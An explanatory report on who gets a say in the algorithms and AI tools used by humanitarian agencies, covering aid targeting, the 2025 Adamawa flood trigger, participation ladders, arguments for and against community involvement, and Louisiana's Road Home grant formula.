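# Who gets a say in AI and algorithms used in crisis response

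## What do algorithms do in a crisis, and who decides about them?

Humanitarian agencies are the UN bodies, Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and charities that deliver emergency aid after a disaster, during a war or where people have fled their homes. Much of their work is deciding which villages to reach first and which households to help when there is not enough for all. They now use algorithms, which are fixed procedures that turn data into a result, for part of that work. Some are simple formulas, such as a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from traits that are easy to record, like the material of its roof. Others are machine-learning models, whose rules software has worked out from large numbers of past examples. Affected people seldom choose either kind. The term covers everyone who lives through a disaster, conflict or displacement, whether or not aid reaches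 them.

Shrinking budgets explain much of the current interest in AI. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, writes that almost 260 million people need assistance and that aid has fallen 25% since 2024. Annan heads research at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large relief charity that uses AI in 20 projects, according to its *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* describes the same trend less favorably, as "the technology of humanitarian austerity".

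### The main uses

The use of algorithms with the most at stake for a household is choosing who receives aid, which agencies call targeting. Two British aid officials wrote in the foreword to *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), that AI already influences targeting, eligibility decisions and fraud detection. In a current vaccination project, the IRC is combining AI with satellite imagery to find children whom census records have missed because fighting displaced whole communities. Annan expects the tool to find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by a quarter, but the pilots in Somalia had not started as of October 2026.

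After a disaster strikes, algorithms can help assess the damage. Disha, a UN initiative whose partners include Google and McKinsey, uses AI to estimate which buildings are damaged by comparing satellite images from before and after events such as the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela. A sister project looks for mass movements in anonymised mobile phone data to learn where people are fleeing. Disha's product lead told the news agency AFP that the aim is to keep responders from going to the wrong place while people wait somewhere else (Geo News, *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, 2026).

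Aid groups use forecasting tools to act before a disaster does harm. In Kogi, a Nigerian state where the Niger and Benue rivers meet, the charity GiveDirectly used AI-powered flood forecasts in 2025 to send thousands of families about $105 each, weeks before the water peaked. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) explains that the cash mattered because many households in Kogi hear and believe the warnings but cannot afford to act on them. One recipient left home ahead of the flood, and another built bamboo rafts to protect farm produce. The project's own evaluation found that food insecurity fell.

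Translation is the most ordinary use, and aid workers mostly rely on general-purpose commercial products for it. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and the data charity Data Friendly Space surveyed 2,539 people in 2025, and 35.4% said they used translation and language tools.

The IRC answers people's questions through an information service called Signpost, whose moderators, many of them displaced themselves, have guided nearly 591,000 people one to one. The IRC tested an AI assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before using it with those people. Moderators and protection officers scored its answers for safety, attention to the client and sensitivity to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because roughly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person check every reply and did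 not let the model handle the most sensitive questions. Annan argues for such caution because people living through a crisis are the least able to turn a technology down, dispute its mistakes or stop using it, and that reason applies to every tool above.

### One flood trigger, from idea to cash

Adamawa, a state in north-eastern Nigeria, has a flood tool whose full history is documented. The tool is a trigger, which is a rule set in advance that releases money once a forecast passes a threshold. Agencies call this approach anticipatory action. The rule simply compares two numbers, but the forecasts come from computer models.

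In an earlier, smaller scheme, the International Rescue Committee (IRC) ran a pilot in Adamawa in 2022 with Google.org, Google's charitable arm. IRC staff picked six flood-prone communities after studying flood data, interviewing officials and others, and holding focus groups with farmers. They worked with three government bodies to set thresholds for rainfall, water level and river flow. They registered 2,095 households under the IRC's own criteria. The plan was to give cash to 1,450 of these, with a randomly chosen half receiving it before the flood and the other half after. Later, 24 local volunteers spread the warnings, and the IRC advised community leaders to lend them their authority. Farmers supplied information and later carried messages, but the IRC and the government bodies made the decisions in between.

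The larger scheme followed in 2025. *From pilot to policy* (Katch, 2026), written for OCHA, the UN office that coordinates emergency aid, describes its origins. Agencies working in Nigeria had already made early action a priority and assigned it 5% of their funding appeal, or $45 million. OCHA then coordinated a joint plan with $7 million set aside for it, $5 million from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund and $2 million from the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund. Donor governments decided to pay into both funds but left decisions about individual grants to UN officials. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator endorsed the plan on 11 August 2025.

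A task team under a government chair designed the trigger with OCHA's data centre, using government data. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025), the forecasts come from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European public service that simulates how rain becomes river flow, and Google's Flood Hub, which relies on machine learning. Google's engineers decided how their model predicts a flood, while the task team decided what prediction would be bad enough to trigger a payout.

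In early September GloFAS forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days at Wuroboki, on the Benue, according to *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025), an account by the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecasts before the money was released, the Anticipation Hub (2025) reported. The host government, which had chaired the first step, therefore also had a check at the last.

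The planners decided separately which households to pay, using the government's existing register of poor households. WFP set the payment at 208,182 naira, about $135, which it estimates is the minimum a household of six needs to spend. It also wrote the advice on how to use the cash, and the local responder's role at this stage, filled by the Nigerian Red Cross, was to pass that advice on. WFP says its cash helped 73,370 people, while the Anticipation Hub reports more than 83,500 for WFP and more than 140,000 for all agencies together. The scheme covered four local government areas, while WFP noted that floods hit 112 across the region.

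The flood came as forecast, and the tool worked if judged on speed. But affected people appear in the official accounts almost only as recipients. In November 2025 the Vice-President's office called more than 50 participants to a three-day review in Adamawa. The Anticipation Hub lists ministries, UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and national and international charities. OCHA's *Nigeria*, a summary of the same workshop, adds academics, journalists and local responders. Neither list mentions households that received the cash or missed it, although some of the Nigerian charities may well have spoken for them. When asked who else should come next time, participants named senior officials, private companies and donors.

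The review identified the gap indirectly by recommending a central system for community feedback. It also asked for the registers to cover people who may be missing from them, including people with disabilities, survivors of gender-based violence and children separated from their families. A family missing from the register in September 2025 therefore had no common channel for reporting it.

This is not unique to Nigeria. In Fiji, Katch reports, a technical group made up only of humanitarian organisations designed a cyclone trigger, and a government-led forum reviewed and endorsed it. A revised version from December 2025 allows for community-led action. CLEAR Global's *Participatory approaches to humanitarian technology*, a practical guide from a language charity, describes a similar division of labour across the sector. Funders set the timelines and tend to reward speed and scale. Developers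 often arrive after others have defined the problem, field workers deploy tools from elsewhere, and affected people give feedback after the main design choices have been made. The guide draws on experience and gives no counts, but its description closely matches Adamawa. Numan, in the same state, may be different. There, the Nigerian organisation CRUDAN, Oxfam and partners wrote a separate flood plan. Welthungerhilfe's *Anticipatory Action Plan for Riverine Floods* describes its measures as "locally prioritised".

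### Degrees of participation

Participation can mean any involvement of affected people in decisions about a tool, from hearing about it to controlling it. The usual scale for these degrees comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on urban renewal. Arnstein had watched city officials hold meetings with poor residents and then go ahead with their original plans. Her ladder's eight rungs rank arrangements only by how much power citizens have to determine the outcome. She wrote about American cities, and the right-hand column below applies her rungs to a flood trigger.

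| Rung | Arnstein's group | What it could look like for a flood trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | An agency seats residents on a committee whose only task is to approve its plan |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Staff hold sessions to correct residents' attitudes and leave the plan alone |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Residents learn from the radio which river level releases cash |
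| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Staff ask residents which floods hurt them most, then set the level themselves |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two residents join the trigger committee, where officials can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials must agree on the level |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the votes on who receives the cash |
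| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A residents' association holds the money and sets the rule |

On this scale, the farmers' focus groups of 2022 were consultation, and the Red Cross messages of 2025 were informing. The Nigerian government stood much higher, at partnership or above. Katch is right to emphasize this shift of power away from foreign agencies, but giving a ministry more power does not by itself give flooded households a say. The ladder is clear only when applied to a particular group and a particular decision. Arnstein acknowledged this, writing that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and that a true ladder might need 150 rungs.

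CLEAR Global uses five degrees of participation instead of eight. In the first three, an organisation informs people, gathers their feedback, or engages them in carrying out a project, but it still makes the decisions. In the fourth, people help define both the problem and the solution, with equal power. In the fifth, they lead. The guide recommends the fifth for technologies with high risk or long-term effects, which would include many targeting systems.

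Design has its own vocabulary, which overlaps with this one and causes some confusion. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) defines user-centred design as involving end users when designers look for needs and again when they evaluate a design. It defines co-design as creative cooperation between designers and the people concerned throughout the process. Participatory design grew out of workplace labour organising and openly aims to challenge who holds power, an aim co-design usually lacks. Consultation describes who has authority, in that people give their views and someone else makes the decision. User-centred design is often consultation in this sense, while in co-design the people involved have an agreed influence on what gets built.

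The user of a damage assessment model is an analyst in an agency's office, and the family whose house is graded may never see the model. A team could therefore follow user-centred design fully without meeting an affected person. Project labels are also a poor guide because similar ones can imply different standards. CLEAR Global treats equal decision-making power as the core of "human-centered design", a far higher standard than the one Delgado and colleagues find in user-centred practice. It is more useful to ask what was open to change and who could overrule whom.

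By that test most projects fall low on the ladder. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described their own approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Even among these projects, most consulted people about separate details of a system rather than letting them make the main design decisions. The interviewees often wanted to go further but were limited by time and money, and some projects used human or algorithmic stand-ins instead of the people concerned. The sample covers AI research in general and predates the newest tools, so it cannot show how common these practices are in humanitarian work.

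### What the aid sector has promised

Aid organisations have committed to more than this. Their general term is accountability to affected people, which means the duty to inform, listen to and answer to those they serve. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the heads of UN agencies and the main networks of charities, adopted commitments on it in 2011 and revised them in 2017. The commitments require the leaders of member organisations to build participation into their programmes, share information, act on feedback and complaints, and check the results with the people concerned.

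In the Grand Bargain, agreed at the World Humanitarian Summit in Istanbul in 2016, large donors and agencies used stronger language. Under one heading, they promised a "participation revolution" that would include people receiving aid in making the decisions that affect their lives. The Core Humanitarian Standard, published in 2014 and revised in 2024, turns similar aims into nine commitments against which organisations can have their work audited. The first commitment in the revised version is that people in crisis can exercise their rights and take part in the actions and decisions that affect them. Another covers safe ways to complain.

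On a plain reading, these promises cover algorithms, because using a formula to select households is a decision that affects their lives, whoever wrote the software. However, all three texts are voluntary, and none gives a family a legal claim against an agency that ignores it. They also do not specify which choices about a model, such as its data or its cut-off, people should be able to influence. McElhinney and colleagues wrote their SAFE AI framework partly to connect the standard and the inter-agency commitments to the practical steps of building or buying an AI system.

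### How many aid workers use AI, and with what guidance

Use has run well ahead of rules. In January 2026 the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space repeated their survey and received 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports these results:

| | Share of respondents, January 2026 | Change since mid-2025, in percentage points |
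|---|---|---|
| Have used AI tools for work | 95.3% | +2.2 |
| Use them daily or weekly | 75.0% | +4.6 |
| Have had AI training from their organisation | 34.0% | +2.4 |
| Say their organisation has a formal AI policy | 23.3% | +1.5 |
| Say AI is widely integrated in their organisation | 9.0% | +1.2 |

Another 16% said a policy was being drafted, and 45% said there was none. Respondents chose to take part and described their own habits, so people keen on AI are probably over-represented and the 95% should not be read as a figure for all aid workers. This bias is less likely to explain the gap between use and policy, because both figures come from the same respondents.

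Respondents mostly use AI for office work such as writing, research, summarising and translation. Fewer than 10% use it for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery, and only a small group of specialists uses the models that grade buildings or predict floods. Office work can still affect people in a crisis, for instance when someone pastes a family's case notes into a commercial chatbot. About 30% of respondents also said they now use AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf.

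In a survey of humanitarians, staff of local organisations, who are closest to the crisis, were the most frequent daily users of AI. Yet only 13% of them reported an AI policy, against 31% in international charities and 39% in UN agencies. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026) concludes from the survey that, contrary to what one might have expected, AI is not spreading from the Global North to the South. That is true of its use, but one respondent, Ivan Toga, sees its design differently. Toga, a Red Cross volunteer turned climate negotiator, gave a follow-up interview from a refugee camp in northern Uganda over a connection that kept dropping. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *We need an AI that is good for all of us*, he asked for models that work offline and in local languages, and not for AI "built in Europe and exported to Africa".

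## Why should affected people have a say, and what speaks against it?

The case for involving people in the design of technology is older than AI, but its supporters have never agreed on what involvement should achieve. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known origin of participatory design, in Scandinavian workplaces of the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers there helped unions bargain over new machines so that workers would have more control over their pay and tasks. In the same decades, large American makers of office technology took up participatory design to get better products faster and at lower cost, whether or not the office workers who took part gained anything.

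Participation also has a colonial history. In the 1920s, British officials in tropical Africa governed through local chiefs, whose authority lent legitimacy to rules that local people had to obey. Birhane and colleagues use this history to warn that participation can hide an unequal relationship. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, draw a more hopeful lesson from Scandinavia. They argue that participation was effective there because it was backed by a union that the employer did not control.

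These mixed motives carry over to AI projects. Birhane and colleagues sort the projects' aims into improving an algorithm's performance, improving how people build it, and exploring together what is worth building. A project aimed only at better performance gives participants fixed tasks and little chance to question its purpose. For example, volunteers could carefully document a set of images that someone else then uses to build a system that targets refugees.

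For tools used in aid, the main reasons for participation fit into four arguments:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Residents know things that outsiders and their data miss. A tool built without that knowledge makes avoidable mistakes. | Builders should find out what residents know. |
| Trust and use | Many tools help only if people use them or act on their results. People are readier to adopt what they helped to shape. | Builders should let people help to shape the tool. |
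| Rights | People subject to a decision are entitled to a part in making it. Choosing a tool that allocates aid is such a decision. | Affected people are entitled to a part in choosing and designing the tool. |
| Power | The tool's errors fall on people who cannot easily turn down aid. It is wrong for those who bear the errors to be the only ones without control. | Affected people should have some control that the agency cannot withdraw at will. |

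Most advocates make several of these arguments at once. They justify different amounts of participation, though, and meet different objections.

### What residents know

Ragnet (2024), in *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems*, gives an example from Bidi Bidi, a settlement in Uganda with more than 270,000 South Sudanese refugees. The World Food Programme used fingerprints there to identify people collecting food. The system had trouble reading the fingerprints of old people and of people whose hands were worn by manual labour, so some refugees went without food. Ragnet thinks consulting the community might have revealed the problem earlier.

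It probably would have, but so would a trial run with a hundred people of different ages and jobs. The knowledge argument gives an agency a reason to learn what residents know by whatever method works, and once the agency has learned it, that reason no longer applies. The argument therefore justifies consulting residents but not giving them a veto.

Knowledge of this kind also applies poorly to other places. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that early consultation loses value as a product spreads beyond the place where people were consulted. For example, a company that consulted refugees in Uganda has learned little about flooded farmers in Nigeria.

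Some critics doubt that ordinary people know enough to govern a technical system. In response, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that, in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, communities set the values and aims while specialists handle the technical parameters. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann similarly argues in *How to really democratize AI* that the public does not need to become expert in AI, because good collective decisions also depend on value judgments.

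Many projects already split the work like this. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 AI projects that had a documented way for people to influence decisions. Participants helped define the problem in 85 of them and took part in governance in 72, but helped train a model in only 16 and develop one in 9. The collection does not cover every such project. More than half of those included come from the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya, and the searches were mainly in English and German.

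The weakness of this division is that some technical parameters are value choices. One example is the cut-off in a proxy means test, below which a household counts as poor enough for aid. A low cut-off keeps out most families who are not poor but also misses many who are, while a high one has the opposite effect. A statistician can estimate how many families each option would affect, but is no better placed than others to decide which mistake is worse. Residents can judge that if someone explains it plainly. According to CDAC Network's *Why community engagement is the smart strategy for AI in humanitarian response*, young people in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya, were eager to discuss how technology affected them. Staff of CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, first had to find a way to explain the trade-offs.

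A harder problem is that the people an agency hears from may not represent everyone affected. Sharvari Bondre, a writer on AI ethics, observes that educated people who are comfortable with technology often dominate participatory AI projects while claiming to represent a wider community. Birhane and colleagues write that the people missing are typically the very worst-off, such as those who read poorly, have no time or lack the right connections. *Always the Ideal?* (2024), a study of refugee participation in research based on interviews with 17 practitioners and academics, similarly found that researchers tended to end up with refugees who were easy to reach, spoke English and had a long history with aid organisations.

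One interviewee suggested giving up on a perfectly representative group but still making every effort to hear diverse views. That is good enough if people are included for what they know, because a single labourer with worn fingertips can reveal a fault that affects thousands. It is a much weaker solution when the participants are agreeing to something on everyone else's behalf.

### Trust, and the work of taking part

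A popular argument in the aid sector is that giving affected people a say helps to keep their trust. CDAC Network's director, McElhinney, warns in *Community-in-the-loop* that people lose trust quickly when AI systems outpace their ability to question decisions, and that this trust is hard to rebuild. There is some evidence from outside emergencies that involvement helps. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm for allocating donations. Mushkani and colleagues report that participants came to trust the process more, and that in a test on past data the algorithm gave higher priority to poor areas than human staff had. But this finding on trust covers only people who took part, and an aid agency would also need to know whether others in the community trusted the process more.

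The argument also applies far more to flood warnings, which help only the families who believe them, than to damage assessment models, which can work without families knowing they exist.

One objection to seeking participation for the sake of trust is that an agency could win acceptance by making people feel heard while changing nothing, which critics call participation washing. People might then accept a bad tool that they were right to distrust. Sloane and colleagues point out that development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and that designers have turned to it where they expected public scepticism.

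Taking part is also work, and agencies often ask for it from people in distress. An interviewee in *Always the Ideal?* described refugees as "overburdened, underpaid, often not paid at all". Another interviewee had interviewed the same refugee for two studies. The second time, the refugee recognised her, asked for "your speech" about hearing refugees' voices, and said she would rather have learned what came of the first study. Others described displaced people who were tired of drawing community maps, and refugees who faced gossip because they still lived among people they had questioned for research. *Always the Ideal?* concludes that it may sometimes be better not to promote participation at all. However, it covers participation in research, much of it on gender-based violence, where the risk of reliving trauma is far greater than in a meeting about river levels. It also lacked the funding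 to interview refugees as a group, although three of its 17 interviewees had been displaced.

Sloane and colleagues would treat participation as labour. They think people whose activity improves a machine-learning system should be asked for consent, be able to opt out and be offered pay. This would address the lack of pay but not the distress, and it is doubtful that people can consent freely when the organisation asking them may also decide what aid their community gets next. A cheaper way to spare people further questions is to have AI reanalyse feedback they have already given. McElhinney warns that this can create a false sense of participation, because old answers replace a current conversation.

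### Rights, and the minority in the village

Mushkani and colleagues make the fullest case for participation as a right. They model their "Right to AI" on the French thinker Henri Lefebvre's 1968 claim that residents, not only planners, should shape their city. It would let communities help set an AI system's aims, its use of data and the risks allowed, whereas a right to an explanation or to contest a result lets a person respond to a system that others have built. Their main reason is the democratic principle that decisions affecting the public should include those affected. Ragnet applies similar reasoning to aid and calls for local oversight committees that could modify or reject an AI system.

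Himmelreich (2022) argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* that calls to democratize AI rest on weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) summarize the argument in *Beyond Participatory AI*, participation takes a lot of resources, so it needs a strong justification, such as a system coercing people, having pervasive effects on their lives or drawing them into a cooperative scheme. Himmelreich holds that AI does none of this by itself, and that where it seems coercive, as in the courts, the institution was already coercive. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI because medicine, finance and the courts have come to depend on it. They count this inability to opt out as coercion in a broader sense.

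That is a loose use of the word, but it fits the case of aid better. Ragnet writes that many refugees in Bidi Bidi felt compelled to give their fingerprints because they needed the food. Himmelreich could still reply that the agency held the power, not the scanner. But the refugees would then have a claim to a say in how the agency treats them, including its choice of scanner.

Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic instead of widening participation. Birhane and colleagues partly agree, since they hold that participation exercises run by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics. Himmelreich's approach suits citizens better than refugees. A Nigerian farmer can vote against the government that chaired the flood-trigger team, but a refugee usually has no vote in the host country, and nobody elects a UN agency. In *Don't Give Up on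 Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

The most serious objection to the rights argument in humanitarian work comes from impartiality, the principle that aid should go to people according to need alone. Suppose a village of 100 households has enough cash aid for 30, and 20 of the households are displaced families who arrived last year. If all 100 households vote and the other 80 choose to help only those who have farmed there for five years, the newcomers get nothing, however poor they are.

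Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that local bodies may amplify parochial bias. They propose that communities adapt their rules within broad common standards, with a process for resolving conflicts. In the village, residents could decide which signs of poverty to count but could not exclude a group because it came from elsewhere. Someone outside the village would have to enforce that limit, which reduces local control. But the rights argument requires a limit like this, because newcomers are also subject to the decision and have the same claim as everyone else.

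A formula can also be biased even if nobody voted on it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county took forward cases involving Black and white children. Staff reduced the disparity to 9% by using their own judgment. Because those staff were professional caseworkers, the example supports human checks more directly than it supports participation by families.

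### Power, and who ends up with it

Maas and Moreno Inglés base their argument on domination, a term in political philosophy for living under someone else's arbitrary power. A benevolent dictator may treat people well for years, but those people have no guarantee that it will last. Developers who invite people to take part, and can drop or ignore them at any time, hold a milder form of the same power. Good intentions do not remove that power, so the two want "participation teeth". The law would require design teams to include an independent party who advises on whom to invite and checks what the developers did with the answers. Participants could contest the result.

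This argument applies unusually well to aid because a family that a formula wrongly rejects may go hungry, while the agency that chose the formula faces no comparable harm.

However, when an agency gives up power, local leaders or better-off families may use it to steer a scheme towards their own interests, a problem known as elite capture. Outsiders often find such people convenient, as the example of the British chiefs illustrates. Interviewees in *Always the Ideal?* described "gatekeepers" who did not always represent their communities, women who deferred to men in the room, and refugees who did not want to disturb the existing order. An agency in a hurry is likely to start with the gatekeepers because they are the easiest to find.

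The independent party might resist capture by local leaders, but could also be one more outsider with power over the village. The risk of capture is a strong objection to giving control to whoever claims to speak for a community. It is a weaker objection to checks on everyone with power, such as an appeal open to any household, which restrains a chief as much as an agency. Studies of villages that choose their own aid recipients are a better guide to how often capture happens than a general suspicion of chiefs.

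### From a say to a veto

Only the arguments about rights and power lead to a veto for affected people, because both concern who decides. An agency can learn everything residents know and still overrule them, and it can often win their trust without letting them stop a project. A group that can comment on a tool's features but cannot reject the tool has no say in the most important choice, which is whether to use it. Maas and Moreno Inglés treat the ability to refuse a system as a condition of real control, and McElhinney wants affected people to influence "guardrails and red lines" in high-risk settings.

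Consultation seldom gives people a chance to reject a system outright. Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents on the use of algorithms and surveillance in three American local governments. Allegheny County reported six community meetings about its risk score, but the outside participants it named were professionals such as service providers, advocates, funders and a judge. No document showed families taking part. Families had told other researchers that the score treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but the official documents did not mention that complaint, even as one the county had considered and rejected. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", in which officials record what fits their categories, such as attendance and comments on data, but have no category for a demand not to build the system. They chose the three cases to illustrate different sides of the theory, so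 the study cannot show how common the trap is.

Their most encouraging case is Oakland, California. A local law there bars the city council from approving surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a citizens' Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. The council still makes the final decision. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit contended that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had asked for.

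Māori speakers in New Zealand had something much closer to a veto. Birhane and colleagues report that in 2018 the speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, because they wanted Māori people to build any resulting technology and be its main beneficiaries. They could refuse because they held something that others wanted, which is rarely true of people waiting for food aid. To have a veto, people waiting for aid would need a rule that binds the agency and another way to get the same aid, since otherwise refusing would mean going without.

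A veto also needs limits. One village might fairly reject fingerprint checks for its own residents, but if it could cancel a flood trigger for the whole river, neighbours who wanted the cash would lose it. Delgado and colleagues likewise do not assume that every participatory project should aim to hand ownership to the people affected.

### Does participation matter only if it improves results?

On a purely instrumental view, participation is worthwhile only if it produces a better tool. This view has some appeal in aid. The 2025 flood scheme in Adamawa paid each household about $135, so a consultation costing $13,500 would have used up the payments of 100 households. If the consultation changed nothing, those households could reasonably say they would rather have had the money.

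Someone has to decide what counts as a better result. An ethical review of the Allegheny score found it hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. Making accuracy the standard excluded the families' complaint about poverty from the assessment. The rating of a targeting formula likewise depends on which kind of mistake the agency considers worse. Affected people have a stake in choosing the measure, so a measure chosen without them cannot settle whether they should take part.

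Birhane and colleagues add that many of the benefits, such as skills, confidence and social ties, come slowly and are hard to count, so a cost-benefit analysis may count them as zero. That is fair, but disappointing results should still be able to count against participation. An agency that promises more accurate targeting should have to show that it achieved this. If an agency instead involves people because they have a right to be involved, it promises that they can change the decision, and anyone can check whether they did.

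Giving people a say can respect their rights without improving results. Residents might, for example, use their influence to choose a simpler formula that is slightly less accurate but that they can understand and challenge. On the instrumental view this is a failure unless their understanding leads to better results later, but on the rights view it may be a success, provided that the loss of accuracy does not fall on a minority who had no real say. Neither view supports consulting people on a decision that is already closed. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, participation needs a clear target, such as a specific model or deployment that public input could change. An agency that has already fixed its model, its threshold and its list of households should tell people so instead of holding a meeting to consult them.

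## How do tools designed from outside miss local needs?

The knowledge argument for participation depends on residents catching mistakes that outside designers make. They often would, but how early they can do so depends on where the mistake is. Designers may choose the wrong thing to calculate, start from a map that leaves people out, train a model on poor examples, neglect some languages, or rely on phones that people cannot charge. Better engineering would fix some of these mistakes without residents' input.

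### The wrong quantity: Louisiana's rebuilding grants

Louisiana's Road Home programme used a short formula, without machine learning, to calculate grants for homeowners after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. The hurricanes damaged or destroyed 305,000 homes in the south of the state in 2005, and most owners had too little insurance to rebuild. The formula started with the value of the house before the storm or the cost of repairing it, whichever was lower. Officials then subtracted insurance payments, federal emergency aid and a penalty for owners who had no insurance. Grants were capped at $150,000.

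Take two houses that flooded to the same depth. Each needs $200,000 of repairs, and each owner has received $60,000 from insurance.

| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the storm | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of repairs | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lower of the two | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Insurance payment | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Grant | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Left for the owner to pay | $0 | $100,000 |

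Builders charge about the same on both streets, but house prices depend heavily on the neighbourhood. If the formula had used repair costs alone, both owners would have received $140,000.

Real owners had similar experiences. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated Road Home with two New Orleans news outlets, interviewed Rita Legrand, whose insurance and grant covered all $188,000 of her repairs in Lakeview, an almost entirely white neighbourhood. In Gentilly Woods, which was more than two-thirds Black, Charles and Cynthia Heisser needed $190,000, but Road Home first offered them $32,000. They moved back in 2018, 13 years after the storm.

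The reporters also analysed 91,771 grants. In the poorest areas of New Orleans, owners had to cover 30% of their rebuilding costs after grants, insurance and federal aid, compared with 20% in the richest areas. That equalled more than 43 months of average local earnings in the poorest areas and less than eight months in the richest. State officials disputed the analysis, though Walter Leger, who had led the authority's work on housing, said that using property values now looked like a misstep. The income figures are for whole areas, so they cannot show how any one household fared.

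ProPublica traced the rule to negotiations in early 2006, when Louisiana wanted more federal money and leaders in Washington wanted to limit the cost. Don Powell, who coordinated the rebuilding for President George W. Bush, indicated that nobody had discussed whether the rule would affect people unequally.

The designers knew Louisiana but were outsiders to its poorest neighbourhoods. The state authority's 17-member board had eight Black members, and its chair, Norman Francis, was president of a historically Black university in New Orleans. In June 2006 Francis said that a $50,000 home was unlikely to have $200,000 worth of damage, an assumption that a local builder could have corrected. PolicyLink, a non-profit that later helped gather evidence against the formula, had praised the housing plan at a board meeting that April. Involving local or sympathetic people was evidently not enough to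 prevent the formula's flaw, but testing it on a few real houses from different neighbourhoods might have exposed the problem.

Melanie Ehrlich, a genetics professor who was having her own flooded home rebuilt, saw the problem soon after the programme started. In October 2006 she asked officials to let applicants choose which of the two figures to use, and sent them a chart showing that the people who needed the most help got the least. Leger replied that there wasn't enough money or time to change the cap. He says he later took the complaint to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which let the state count the value of land but insisted on keeping the cap. Ehrlich had found the fault before the state approved the final formula that November, but she had no power to change it.

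In November 2008, fair housing groups and Black homeowners sued HUD and the head of the state authority on behalf of more than 20,000 families. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. US Dept. of Housing*, describes a woman whose house would have cost over $150,000 to rebuild. Officials put its value before the storm at $1,400, so the formula gave her a $1,400 grant.

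In 2010 the trial judge found that the homeowners could probably make an initial case of racial discrimination. He held that the Constitution prevented him from ordering Louisiana to top up past grants, but he barred the state from using home values to calculate the remaining grants. The D.C. Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, reversed that order on 29 March, a day after the two sides told it they were in serious settlement talks.

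The appeals judges thought the evidence of unequal effect was weak, partly because Louisiana had by then removed a $50,000 limit on extra grants for poorer owners. ProPublica's figures cast doubt on this. In the poorer, mostly non-white areas of New Orleans, the extra grants raised the share of damage covered from about 51% to about 70%, still below the share in even the poorest white areas. Across the state, the average grant to a Black homeowner was slightly larger than the overall average, but a larger grant can still cover a smaller share of the damage.

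The settlement came that July. HUD's *Approximately 1,300 homeowners in four parishes to receive $62 million* (2011) explains that the money was for owners who still could not repair and live in their homes. Claims Journal (2011) reported that this left out about 5,000 households, including those of two plaintiffs who had already moved back, even if returning had taken all their savings or a new mortgage. ProPublica reported that fewer than 500 people received anything. HUD has since stopped states from using its disaster grants to compensate owners for losses, so home values no longer enter the calculation.

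The state itself estimated in 2010 that Road Home's use of home values to calculate grants had cost 25,000 New Orleans owners $1.2 billion. Better engineering would not have prevented the shortfall, because the rule would have produced it even if every calculation had been correct. The programme needed a different rule, and either more money or smaller grants for other recipients.

### Gaps in the data

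Even a sound formula can fail if the data put into it are wrong, and Road Home also had this problem. Officials first valued the Heissers' house at $83,000. Charles Heisser appealed, arguing that they had missed tens of thousands of dollars in improvements, and a new appraisal came to $135,000. The grant rose from $32,000 to about $83,500. Heisser could contest the figure because he had papers explaining how the programme had reached it, but only after the decision. The correction did not change the formula, and the family's total aid still covered only 70% of the repair estimate.

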